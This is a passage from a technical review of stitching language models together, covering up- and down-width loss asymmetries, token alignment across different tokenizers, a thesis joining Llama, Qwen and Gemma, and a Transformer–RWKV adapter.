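| Pair | Upward cost, nats | Cost of the larger model's round trip | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The loss added by the round trip is an upper estimate of the loss added by the restriction to the slice, because another way of choosing a point in the slice might add less. This rank limit therefore accounts for at most about an eighth of the loss added by stitching upward for GPT-2, a sixth for Pythia and a third for Gemma. The rest, which is most of the added loss in every pair, arises because the smaller model's vectors don't contain what the larger model's later layers use, at least not in a form this affine map can convert.

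Mapping vectors through so few dimensions can add so little loss because the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. *Linear operators between language model families* reports that the 768 directions with the greatest variance hold 98.6% of the variance in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model (width 896), but only 75.7% in the 7B model (width 3,584). The added loss should therefore increase as the difference in width grows, although variance is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

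*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) provides evidence on this last point from within single models. It studies lenses like the tuned lens, each the identity matrix plus a learned correction. For GPT-2 small, the best rank-64 approximation to the correction kept only 59% of the sum of its squared entries, and cutting the trained correction down to rank 64 raised the error in the final prediction by 54%. But a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. Two very different matrices can give almost the same output because they need to agree only on the vectors the model produces, and only in the respects that the fixed final layers preserve.

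Similarly, an affine map trained on next-token prediction might do better than one of the same rank fitted by direct matching. The added loss the table shows for upward stitches therefore depends on the fitting method, and the best possible affine map may add less. This is another reason not to treat the 0.39 nats by which the upward Pythia stitch trails Pythia-70m as a fixed distance between how the two models store information.

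The pairs also differ in ways that the split can't separate. The smaller model has 75% of the larger one's width for GPT-2, 67% for Pythia and 64% for Gemma, and the loss added by stitching upward rises in the same order. That fits the rank argument, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the Gemma joint lies much later in the models than the other two. Chen and colleagues chose a late joint because they wanted to use this pair for steering. Only nine layers of Gemma-2-9B remain after the joint to compute anything that the smaller model's vectors lack.

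The Gemma maps were also fitted on only a quarter as many positions as the others. This is unlikely to matter much, because each output coordinate of the upward map depends on 2,304 matrix entries and one offset, so there are still about 10,000 positions per fitted number.

### The reference loss

In every pair, the upward stitch has a higher excess loss over its back model than the downward stitch, by 0.24 nats for Pythia, 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.71 for Gemma. This doesn't by itself show that upward stitches predict text worse, because the upward stitch is compared with the larger model, which has the lower loss. Its excess would be higher even if both stitched models predicted text equally well.

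The difference between the two excesses is the sum of two terms:

(upward loss − downward loss) + (smaller model's loss − larger model's loss)

The second term is the effect of the reference, and the first compares the joined models directly:

| Pair | Difference in excess | Difference between the joined models | Effect of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.30 |
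| Gemma-2 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

For Pythia and GPT-2, the first term is negative, so the upward stitch predicts text better than the downward one. It looks worse only because it is compared with a stricter reference. Gemma is the only pair whose upward stitch predicts text worse than its downward one, and the reference explains less than a quarter of the difference between directions.

The loss itself is the right figure for choosing between two joined models to predict text. The excess is better for judging how well a back model works with another model's vectors, because it removes the effect of the back model's own quality. Neither figure isolates the effect of width.

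The two directions also run different numbers of layers, which complicates the comparison. The upward Pythia stitch runs 11 layers (three of the smaller model, then eight of the larger), while the downward stitch runs seven (four of the larger, then three of the smaller). For GPT-2, the totals are 20 upward and 16 downward. For Gemma, the downward stitch runs more layers, 39 compared with 29, because it uses 33 layers of Gemma-2-9B before the last six of Gemma-2-2B. In all three pairs, the direction with more layers has the lower loss. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to attribute the Gemma result to width alone. Comparing both directions at several stitching depths for each pair would help separate the effects of width and layer count.

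Direction can also matter when two models have the same width. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the loss added by stitching models with different activation functions depended on which model came first.

### Larger and more unequal pairs

Gemma-2-9B has about three and a half times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, and the other pairs differ by factors of roughly two to three. Researchers have since studied more unequal pairs, but mostly with measures other than the next-token loss of a stitched model.

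*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) examines how to turn a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters into one with 410 million. Ridge regression between the two models' internal vectors reached an R² of 0.84, meaning a linear map explained 84% of the variance. But the models' weights corresponded only weakly, and projecting the larger model's weights down to the smaller width destroyed the model's function. The results also became less reliable at large width ratios, because the calculations became ill-conditioned, so small input errors caused large output errors. The regression result supports the idea that models of very different sizes in a family hold related information. It doesn't show how much a stitch would increase next-token loss, since the unexplained 16% of the variance could be irrelevant to the later layers or essential to them.

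*Linear operators between language model families* fits maps in both directions between GPT-2 and five wider models from other families. Its measure is R² after discounting what the current token alone predicts. The maps into GPT-2 score between 0.37 and 0.47. In the opposite direction the scores range from 0.14 to 0.47:

| Wider model | Into GPT-2 | From GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.371 | 0.159 |
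| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.439 | 0.466 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.470 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.472 | 0.232 |

In four of the five pairs, the downward map explains more variance than the upward one, as expected from the rank argument. The Qwen pair doesn't show this asymmetry, and maps into OLMo-1B explain little variance from any source model, including the much wider Mistral-7B (0.150). Width is only part of the explanation, and the predictability of the target model's vectors seems to matter more. These models also differ in tokenizer and training data, differences that Chen and colleagues chose their pairs to avoid.

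*BridgeKV* (2026) tests a more unequal downward pair, in which Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters processes the prompt and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion writes the answer. Its maps convert the attention cache, the stored vectors that let later tokens look up information from earlier ones, so the method is related to residual-stream stitching but not identical to it. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, linear maps scored 64.38 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers, and adding a small nonlinear branch raised the score to 66.99. This shows that a linear map can support usable answers across an eightfold difference in size. The comparison includes only different connecting layers, not either model on its own, so it doesn't measure how much quality the joined system loses.

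## What if the two models split text into different tokens?

A stitch converts one vector at a time, so fitting it requires knowing which vector in the front model corresponds to which in the back model. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing pairs of models that share a tokenizer. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so one may treat "sunglasses" as a single token while another splits it into "sun" and "glasses".

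This example uses the sentence "These sunglasses mark a milestone" and two invented tokenizers. A token's end offset is the number of characters from the start of the sentence to the end of the token. Each space belongs to the word that follows it.

| Model | Tokens | End offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Front | These, sunglasses, mark, a, mile, stone | 5, 16, 21, 23, 28, 33 |
| Back | These, sun, glasses, mark, a, milest, one | 5, 9, 16, 21, 23, 30, 33 |

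Suppose two models read "These sunglasses mark a", and only the second splits "sunglasses" into "sun" and "glasses". Pairing tokens by position matches "These" with "These", but then "sunglasses" with "sun", "mark" with "glasses" and "a" with "mark". Every later pair is also off by one token, so a map fitted on such pairs learns to turn many words into the word before.

The next-token targets differ as well. After "These", the next token is "sunglasses" for the front model and "sun" for the back model. After "mile", the back model has no correct next token, because none of its tokens starts there. Even a token that both vocabularies contain usually has a different number in each. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same sequence and vocabulary mismatches for a method that trains one model to imitate another.

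Different tokens also make losses hard to compare. Suppose one model gives "sunglasses" a probability of 0.05 after "These", while another gives "sun" 0.1 and then "glasses" 0.5. The probabilities of the pieces multiply, so both models give the whole word a probability of 0.05 and have a total loss of 3.0 nats. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses this rule to carry scores from one model's tokens to another's. But the loss per token is 3.0 for the first model and 1.5 for the second. Dividing by a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bytes, removes the difference. Here both models would have a loss of 0.27 nats per byte, counting the space before the word. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) uses bytes to compare models.

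### Keeping only text with identical cuts

The simplest remedy is to discard text that the two tokenizers split differently. A strict filter keeps a passage only if both tokenizers split all of it the same way, so it rejects the example sentence. A finer filter keeps single tokens that cover exactly the same characters in both models. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* calls these strict one-to-one groups. In the example sentence, the finer filter keeps "These", "mark" and "a".

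The finer filter is enough for direct matching, where it doesn't matter that "mark" is the third token in one model and the fourth in the other. Task-loss training needs whole sequences, and the strict filter supplies sequences in which every position has a matching position in the other model and a target.

Strict filtering discards most of the text when passages are long. If two thirds of 32-token passages pass the filter and tokenization differences occur independently, about 20% of 128-token passages pass. At 512 tokens, the length Chen and colleagues used for their smaller models, about 0.15% pass. The remaining text is probably plainer than average, because tokenizers tend to split rare words and long numbers differently.

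### Matching tokens that end at the same character

Matching tokens by end offset keeps more of the text. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two tokens that end at the same character reflect the same text. For example, the front model's vector for "sunglasses" and the back model's vector for "glasses" both reflect the text up to character 16. The back model's vector for "sun" reflects the text only up to character 9, even though "sun" and "sunglasses" start at the same character.

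In the example, both tokenizers end a token at characters 5, 16, 21, 23 and 33. This gives five pairs: "These" with "These", "sunglasses" with "glasses", "mark" with "mark", "a" with "a", and "stone" with "one". The vectors for "sun", "mile" and "milest" are unpaired.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, find such pairs in a single pass through the text:

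1. Take the next token from each model and compare the text they stand for.
2. If the text is the same, keep the two vectors as a pair and move on.
3. If it differs, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, and repeat until the two sides agree.
4. Keep only the vector of the last token on each side.

For "milestone", the procedure first compares "mile" on the front side with "milest" on the back side. The front side is shorter, so it adds "stone". The back side is now shorter, so it adds "one", and the two sides match. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this on 1,000 texts, the procedure reached the end of 99.2% of them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for a second pair of models. Most failures involved chat text, often with curly quotes, emoji or other special characters. The percentages count texts, so they don't show how many tokens within each text went unpaired.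 Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs to train a shared feature dictionary for two models, and they also fitted a linear stitch between the Llama and Qwen models.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extend the procedure to four tokenizers by repeatedly lengthening whichever text is shortest until all four match. They used the pairs to train one feature dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each. Features computed from one model explained 73 to 79% of the variance of another's vectors, more than the best affine stitch did on any of the twelve ordered pairs. The comparison slightly favors the dictionary because its conversion used information about the size of the target model's activations.

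Other work finds the shared boundaries from character offsets. *CSD* (2026) extends whichever side ends earlier until both end at the same character. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) finds every point where both tokenizers have a boundary. If one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula" and the other into "form" and "ula", both have a boundary after "form", so the word yields two groups rather than one.

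*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a looser rule that pairs every token with the other model's token that ends at the same point or, if there is none, the next one to end after it. In the example, this pairs "mile" with "milest", which covers two more letters. In the other direction, the rule pairs the back model's "sun" with the front model's "sunglasses". That pair is worse because the front model's vector already contains the word that the back model still has to predict. A map can fit such pairs partly by using information about later text, which it won't have when the joined model writes new text.

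Gorbett and Jana used ridge regression to map one model's final vectors to another's, then passed the mapped vectors to the second model's output head, so none of the second model's layers ran. Other language models scored the generated text from 1 to 10. Across 23 larger pairs, the score correlated at 0.898 with the share of tokens that matched at corresponding positions. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 matched on 92.5% of tokens and scored 3.9 to 4.5 when joined, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. Gemma matched other families on about 23% of tokens and produced incoherent text when joined to them.

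The match rate can't fully explain the scores, because it is the same in both directions while the scores differ. Passing Mistral-Nemo's vectors to Qwen2.5-14B's output head gave a score of 4.13, and the reverse gave 1.86, although the match rate was 67.2% both ways. The very low match rates may also partly reflect how the comparison works. Gemma's vocabulary marks a leading space with a different symbol from Llama's and Qwen's, so comparing raw vocabulary entries would count many tokens with identical text as different.

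A less careful choice of partner token can miss part of a word. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which passes stored attention data between models, re-splits each of the receiving model's tokens with the other model's tokenizer and keeps either the first piece or the longest. If the receiving model has the token "sunglasses", the first piece is "sun", whose vector was computed without "glasses". The longest piece, "glasses", is the right one here, but if the receiving model had "milestone" as one token, the longest piece would be "milest", which misses the ending.

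### Averaging over words or whole passages

Averaging each model's vectors over a word makes it possible to pair every word, however many tokens each model splits it into. In the example, this gives five pairs. The front model's vector for "sunglasses" is paired with the average of the back model's vectors for "sun" and "glasses", and the front model's average for "mile" and "stone" is paired with the back model's average for "milest" and "one".

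Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use a form of this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* to find neurons that respond alike in separately trained models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. They average each neuron's activity between the byte boundaries that both tokenizers share. The number of matched neurons grew steadily with model size, and the trend disappeared when they deliberately corrupted the alignment of the inputs. *ABLE* (2026) pools over words instead. It takes a score for how much each token contributed to a model's answer, spreads that score evenly over the token's characters and adds up the character scores in each word.

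Pooling over a whole passage gives one pair of vectors per passage. Gorbett and Jana do this when they measure how similar two models are. They average the final vectors over all tokens, which for the example sentence would be six vectors in one model and seven in the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies end matching only at the end of each prompt, pairing the last tokens, here "stone" and "one".

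Averages are better suited to comparing models than to stitching them. Averaging leaves much less data, because the 180,000 passages that give Chen and colleagues about 92 million positions would give only 180,000 pairs. It can also hide errors, since a map that is too high by one at "mile" and too low by one at "stone" has the right average for "milestone". A stitched model has to convert every position separately, so a map fitted on averages would be applied to vectors unlike those it was fitted on.

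### Running the joined model

None of these methods changes what happens when the joined model runs. The front model's tokenizer still splits the text, so the back model receives six vectors for a sentence it would normally represent with seven. No vector stands for "sun" alone, and the back model's layers have to process sequences that did not occur in training.

Generating text adds another step, because the back model outputs tokens from its own vocabulary, and each one has to be converted back to text before the front tokenizer can process it. For example, if the back model outputs "sun" after "These" and then "glasses", the front tokenizer merges "sun" and "glasses" into "sunglasses". The front model then has to discard its vector for "sun" and compute one for "sunglasses".

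*Swarm Telepathy* (2026) avoids this by letting both models keep their own tokens. A trained attention layer passes information from the sender's tokens to the receiver's, and each receiver token can use only sender tokens that end no later than it does. If the example's front model were the sender, the receiver's token "sun" could use "These" but not "sunglasses". This attention layer is more complex than an affine stitch.

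### A thesis on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Tedeschini's master's thesis from the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures* (2026), extends Chen and colleagues' work to models from different developers. The thesis is not peer-reviewed, and its experiments had to fit on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. It uses the strict filter, and the "sunglasses" and "milestone" examples come from it.

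Tedeschini joined Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B, each at roughly 70 to 80% of its depth. He first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model at that depth, hoping that SAE features would depend less on the tokenizer than raw vectors do. In the joined model, the front model's SAE encoder turns a vector into feature values, an affine map turns these into values for the back model's features, and the back model's SAE decoder turns the result into a vector for the remaining layers. Only the affine map is trained at this stage, to minimize next-token loss. A second variant, called one-block, trains the encoder, map and decoder together from scratch.

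Neither bridge is an affine map between the two residual streams, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Each SAE also has eight features per coordinate of its model's vector, so a full matrix from Llama's features to Qwen2.5-3B's would have about 537 million entries, compared with 8.4 million for a direct map between their residual streams. Training used at most 11.5 million tokens per pass. A success with these bridges is therefore weaker evidence that the two models' vectors correspond in a simple way than a success with Chen and colleagues' small matrices.

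Tedeschini took 360,000 passages of 32 tokens from OpenWebText and kept those that both tokenizers cut identically. He then tested the maps on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The SAE-space variant gave these losses, in nats per token:

| Joined models | Back model alone | Fitted and tested on filtered text | Fitted on filtered text, tested on unfiltered | Fitted and tested on unfiltered text |
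|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-3B | 2.23 | 3.26 | 10.44 | 6.72 |
| Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.27 | 10.70 | 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.26 | 11.37 | 6.33 |

On filtered text, the joined models predict much better than chance, with a perplexity of about 26. One-block training lowers the losses only slightly, to between 3.14 and 3.23. On unfiltered text, the maps fitted on filtered text have losses close to those of a uniform guess, which are 11.9 for Qwen's vocabulary and 12.5 for Gemma's.

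The losses above 10 probably come from the scoring as well as the map. If the test compares each prediction from the front model's positions with the back model's token at the same position, one extra split shifts every later target by one. A joined model that correctly predicted "mark" after "sunglasses" would then lose points for not predicting "glasses". The benchmark results support this, since joined models whose maps were fitted on filtered text answer some unfiltered questions well above chance.

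Tedeschini's losses on filtered text also have problems. He reports that filtering removed 30 to 40% of the text and that 70 to 80% remained, but these ranges don't match. He gives Gemma-2-2B a single baseline of 2.42 for both of its pairs, although each pair of tokenizers produces its own filtered text. The baseline and the joined models may have been tested on different passages. It isn't clear which way the comparison is biased, because plainer text would make the joined models look better and a context of only 32 tokens would make them look worse.

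Tedeschini considers the increase of 35 to 46% over the back model comparable to what Chen and colleagues found when stitching a smaller model into a larger one. But all three of his pairs stitch a wider model into a narrower one, and in that direction Chen and colleagues' losses rose by only 8 to 17%.

### Benchmark scores

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short text, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects. Guessing gives 25% on both. The maps fitted on filtered text scored as follows, in percent:

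| Joined models | HellaSwag, back model alone | HellaSwag, SAE-space | HellaSwag, one-block | MMLU, back model alone | MMLU, SAE-space | MMLU, one-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-3B | 70.79 | 65.25 | 65.99 | 63.66 | 42.22 | 34.74 |
| Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-2B | 54.11 | 37.54 | 38.78 | 51.64 | 28.30 | 56.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B | 54.11 | 33.72 | 35.21 | 51.64 | 24.64 | 19.37 |

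The Llama-Qwen pair does best, scoring only about five points below Qwen2.5-3B alone on HellaSwag. The other two pairs have nearly the same loss on filtered text but score 15 to 20 points below Gemma, so the loss is a poor guide to what the joined models can do.

The HellaSwag scoring method makes the comparison harder to trust. A model's answer is the ending with the lowest loss, but the joined model often makes a different number of predictions than the back tokenizer has targets. Tedeschini cuts both lists to the length of the shorter one. For the ending "put on her sunglasses and left", the front model in the example would make six predictions for seven targets. After "sunglasses", the prediction for "and" is scored against "glasses", the prediction for "left" is scored against "and", and the target "left" is dropped. This can affect all four endings to different degrees. The error grows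 with the number of places where the two tokenizers split the text differently, so part of the gap between the model pairs may come from scoring.

MMLU avoids this problem because each answer is a single letter, which every tokenizer represents as one token. That should make it the cleaner test, but its results are less consistent. Joining Llama to Gemma with one-block training gives 56.16%, above Gemma alone, probably because Llama (62.50% alone) supplies knowledge that Gemma lacks. The same pair gets only 28.30% with the SAE-space map. For the Llama-Qwen pair, the SAE-space map does better than one-block training. Joining Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma never gives a score clearly above guessing. Tedeschini suggests that Llama may have a more accessible representation, but he gives one score per configuration, without the spread across repeated fits, so an unlucky training run could also explain the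 difference.

Tedeschini also tested the Qwen-Gemma pair on nine English prompts in which a Chinese word replaced one English word, although the stitch was trained only on English text. After "She picked a 花 from the", where 花 means "flower", the joined model continued with "garden". After "If today is Monday, 明天 will be", where 明天 means "tomorrow", it produced "the" instead of "Tuesday". Tedeschini takes the successes as a sign that the stitch transfers concepts independently of language. This evidence is weak because the surrounding English words often suggest the answer by themselves, and a few prompts can't show which explanation is right.

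### One tokenizer for both ends

Because of a configuration error, Tedeschini found a setup with no alignment problem. The front model's tokenizer splits the input into tokens, supplies the training targets and turns the output back into text. The back model still has its own vocabulary, so each of its output scores is meant for a different token from the one the front tokenizer assigns to it.

Suppose number 7 is "mark" in the front vocabulary but "river" in the back vocabulary. When "mark" is the right word, the front tokenizer gives 7 as the target, so the stitch has to produce vectors that make the back model's frozen layers score "river" highest. The front tokenizer then decodes 7 as "mark". This works only if the back vocabulary is at least as large as the front one, because otherwise some targets would have no score. Llama's 128,256 entries fit within Qwen's 151,665, and both fit within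 Gemma's 256,128.

The losses are high, between 6.2 and 7.6 nats, but HellaSwag accuracy ranges from 34 to 49%. On MMLU, the Llama-Qwen pair reaches 50.57% with one-block training, which is higher than the same pair scores with filtered text and the proper tokenizers. The setup is practical because every front position has exactly one target and no text needs to be discarded. However, the back model can output a token ID that the front vocabulary doesn't contain, which makes decoding fail, and some of the generated text is garbled.

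The back model's own vectors for a text lead to its own token numbers, so a stitch that produces the front model's numbers can't be reproducing those vectors. It produces other vectors that get the required output from the frozen layers, and Tedeschini's plots show the two sets of vectors apart. This explanation fits better than Tedeschini's, which is that the two models agree on meaning strongly enough to overcome a mismatch in vocabulary. The task would be easier if the two vocabularies happened to give many common words the same number, and comparing the two lists would show whether they do.

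## Can models with different architectures be joined?

Every stitch described so far joins two Transformers. Kotama and colleagues joined a Transformer to a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier tokens differently. They call the resulting models NinaXander.

Each layer of a Transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token read so far. This attention cache, or KV cache, grows with the text. RWKV, the recurrent architecture in the experiment, instead keeps a running average of the earlier tokens' values, with weights that depend on the tokens and fade with distance. Its memory stays the same size regardless of the text's length.

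Both architectures have a residual stream, and the back model builds its own cache or running average from the converted vectors, so a stitch doesn't need to convert either kind of memory. It is still unclear whether the vectors that one kind of layer produces contain what the other kind uses.

The two models are RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, here called RWKV and Pythia. Both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer, so their tokens match one to one and neither direction maps vectors into a narrower space. Their developers pretrained both on the Pile and then tuned them to follow instructions, partly on similar data. This removes most of the differences that complicated earlier comparisons, but Kotama and colleagues didn't run the same method on two Transformers of this size. Their results therefore show whether such a join works, but not how much of the drop in performance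 comes from the different architectures and how much from separate training.

### One adapter for 32 layers

Chen and colleagues fitted a separate pair of maps for each pair of layers. Kotama and colleagues instead trained one network, the adapter, that converts vectors at any layer and in both directions. It converts an RWKV vector into a Pythia vector as follows:

1. Subtract the average of each coordinate at that layer and divide by its standard deviation.
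2. Pass the result through RWKV's encoder, which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers in a shared space. A normalization step then fixes the vector's average and length.
3. Pass the shared vector through Pythia's decoder.
4. Multiply by the standard deviations of Pythia's coordinates at that layer and add their averages.

The opposite direction uses Pythia's encoder and RWKV's decoder. Each of the four encoders and decoders has an input matrix, a small nonlinear block with two matrices, and an output matrix, which makes sixteen matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and 268.5 million parameters in total. That is 1.9% of the two models' combined size and sixteen times the size of one affine map. Separate affine maps for all 32 layers and both directions would need about 1.07 billion parameters. The adapter takes no input indicating which layer a vector comes from, and only the averages and standard deviations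 in the first and last steps differ between layers.

The training loss is

‖*D*ᵣ(*z*ᵣ + *ξ*ᵣ) − *x*ᵣ‖² + ‖*D*ₚ(*z*ₚ + *ξ*ₚ) − *x*ₚ‖² + λ‖*z*ᵣ − *z*ₚ‖²

where the subscripts *r* and *p* stand for RWKV and Pythia, *x* is a standardized vector, *z* is its encoded version in the shared space, *D* is a decoder and *ξ* is random noise. The first two terms train each decoder to rebuild its own model's vectors. The third pulls together the two encoded vectors for the same token. Kotama and colleagues set λ to 1.

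No term in the loss compares a converted vector, *D*ₚ(*z*ᵣ), with the Pythia vector it should match. The other terms train the conversion indirectly. Pythia's decoder learns to turn *z*ₚ into *x*ₚ, and the third term makes *z*ᵣ nearly equal to *z*ₚ, so the decoder can use *z*ᵣ almost as well. If the two encoded vectors were identical, converting from RWKV would be exactly as accurate as rebuilding Pythia's vector from itself. This design could also save work when joining more models, since a third model would need only its own encoder and decoder. The drawback is that a small difference in the shared space can become a large one after decoding, and the loss doesn't directly penalize the resulting error. Kotama and colleagues didn't train the same adapter with a direct target, so the effect of the indirect route on accuracy is unknown.

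Without the noise, the encoders could make the third term small by giving every token almost the same encoded vector, with tiny differences that the decoders then magnify. Random noise drowns out tiny differences, so the encoded vectors have to vary more from token to token. Even so, a component that is the same for all tokens accounts for 65% of the encoded vectors' squared length. The correlation between the two models' encoded vectors is 0.965 with this component and 0.901 without it.

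The training text was small and uniform, with 2,075 passages of 112 tokens each (about 232,000 token positions), all from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Chen and colleagues used about 400 times as many token positions for their smaller models.

### How accurate are the converted vectors?

On Alpaca text that the adapter hadn't been trained on, the average R² over all 32 layers was:

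| Vectors to be rebuilt | From the same model | From the other model | From the other model, tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.711 | 0.559 | −0.592 |
| RWKV | 0.695 | 0.590 | −0.609 |

Most of the error arises even when the adapter stays within one architecture. Encoding a Pythia vector and decoding it back into Pythia loses 29% of the variance, and starting from RWKV instead adds another 15 percentage points. Reconstructing RWKV's vectors loses about 31%, and starting from Pythia adds about 10 points. The shared space is as wide as the models, so it shouldn't have to discard much. Kotama and colleagues suspect the training noise, among other causes, but they didn't isolate the reason.

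The shuffled test paired each token's vector with the vector of a random other token. An R² of 0 means that a prediction is no better than the average vector, and a prediction for the wrong token is worse than that. If the predictions have 0.6 times the variance of the true vectors and are unrelated to them, the squared error is 1.6 times the variance of the true vectors and R² is −0.6, which is close to the measured value. The adapter must therefore be converting information about the particular token, because shuffling would not affect a map that only produced typical-looking Pythia vectors. The test doesn't show whether that information is meaning, grammar, position or simply which word the token is.

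Affine maps fitted directly at five of the layers did nearly as well as the adapter, reaching 87% of its R² in one direction and 93% in the other. The trained adapter still depends on its nonlinear blocks, because its R² falls below zero without them.

### Accuracy on science questions

Kotama and colleagues tested the joined models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Easy (2,376 questions) and SciQ (1,000). They counted the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability as the model's answer. Random guessing scores about 25%. Pythia alone scores 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, while RWKV alone scores 61.8% and 67.0%.

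Each joined model runs 32 layers in total. The table gives percent accuracy on ARC-Easy and SciQ by the number of layers the front model runs. In the last two columns, the vectors pass through the adapter but return to the model they came from.

| Front layers | RWKV into Pythia | Pythia into RWKV | RWKV back into RWKV | Pythia back into Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 / 70.9 | 62.2 / 69.2 | 62.8 / 68.5 | 62.2 / 74.8 |
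| 9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 57.3 / 64.6 | 59.8 / 66.7 | 62.7 / 74.8 |
| 17 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 54.8 / 59.8 | 57.4 / 71.1 |
| 25 | 47.0 / 51.1 | 59.6 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 57.9 | 59.4 / 70.1 |

All eight joined models do far better than guessing but significantly worse than Pythia alone on both sets. Only the 70.9% on SciQ, when RWKV runs the first five layers, is significantly better than RWKV alone. That advantage disappears when options are scored by total instead of average log-probability, and the comparison is one of many made without correction for multiple testing.

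Accuracy falls steadily as the joint moves deeper when RWKV runs first, but dips and then recovers when Pythia runs first. Neither explanation for the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 stitches can account for this, because the widths are equal and every joined model runs the same number of layers. R² doesn't explain it either. For RWKV into Pythia, R² is 0.570 with five front layers and 0.567 with 25, while accuracy on ARC-Easy drops from 59.6% to 47.0%.

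In the last two columns, accuracy falls by about ten points when RWKV's own vectors go through the adapter and back into RWKV, so the problem occurs whenever RWKV runs first, even without a change of architecture. When Pythia runs the first 25 layers, accuracy is almost the same whether the last seven layers are RWKV's (59.6% and 69.9%) or Pythia's own (59.4% and 70.1%). RWKV is the weaker model, but that alone doesn't explain why running it first gives scores far below its own 61.8% and 67.0%. Most likely, the adapter loses something in RWKV's later vectors that matters for the answer but contributes little to their variance, though Kotama and colleagues didn't test this.

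Developers had also tuned Pythia on a collection of tasks that includes both question sets, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability remains after the models are joined. At least 23 test questions appear word for word in the tuning data, but removing them changes no score by more than 0.22 points.

The joined models can also generate text. With five front layers, the models joined in either direction name Paris as the capital of France. They also complete "Water is made of hydrogen and" with "hydrogen", as RWKV does on its own. The joined models do much worse on Wikipedia articles than on the instruction text used to train the adapter.

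### What do the last layers add?

High scores could come from the front model alone, with the back model's layers doing little more than passing the vectors along. To check this, Kotama and colleagues ran only Pythia's first layers and sent the result straight to its final normalization and unembedding.

Pythia cut off after five layers scores 26.8% on ARC-Easy and 30.5% on SciQ, barely above guessing. Stitching RWKV's last 27 layers on at that point raises the scores to 62.2% and 69.2%, so the RWKV layers can use what Pythia's first five layers produce. However, RWKV alone scores about the same, so this result doesn't show that Pythia's layers contribute anything that RWKV's first five wouldn't.

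The joined model's advantage over stopping early shrinks as it keeps more Transformer layers. On ARC-Easy, the advantage is 16.9 points with 17 Transformer layers and a statistically insignificant 2.1 points with 25. When RWKV runs the first five layers and Pythia the other 27, the joined model does no better than Pythia stopped after 27 layers.

Stopping early is also a weak baseline at shallow depths because it shares the logit lens's weakness. Adding an affine map, as the tuned lens does, would probably raise the 26.8%.

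One practical benefit is a smaller KV cache. A joined model with five Transformer layers needs 5/32 of Pythia's cache, or 0.31 GiB instead of 2.00 GiB for a text of 4,096 tokens. But RWKV alone needs no such cache and is about as accurate, so this configuration is useful mainly for showing that the join works.

### Do matching layer numbers matter?

Kotama and colleagues always joined the models at the same layer number. For example, they fed the output of RWKV's layer 10 into Pythia's layer 11, which normally receives the output of Pythia's layer 10. To find out whether same-numbered layers are especially similar, they compared the vectors from every RWKV layer with those from every Pythia layer, without applying the adapter.

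The first comparison used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. CKA averaged 0.05 for RWKV and Pythia layers with the same number and 0.03 for all other pairs. Only 2 of the 32 RWKV layers matched best with the Pythia layer of the same number, while 26 matched best with Pythia's first or last layer.

The second comparison fitted a linear map between each of the 1,024 pairs of layers. R² ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, with an average of 0.87 for layers with the same number and 0.84 for the others. These values are too high because Kotama and colleagues measured them on the same 22,400 vectors they used for fitting. With 4,096 inputs per prediction, an ordinary least-squares fit on that many vectors would explain about 18% of the variance even if the inputs were noise. The maps also used unstandardized vectors, so a few coordinates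 with large values could dominate the score. The comparison shows that layers with the same number have only a small advantage in a linear fit, but it does not show that any two layers could be joined successfully.

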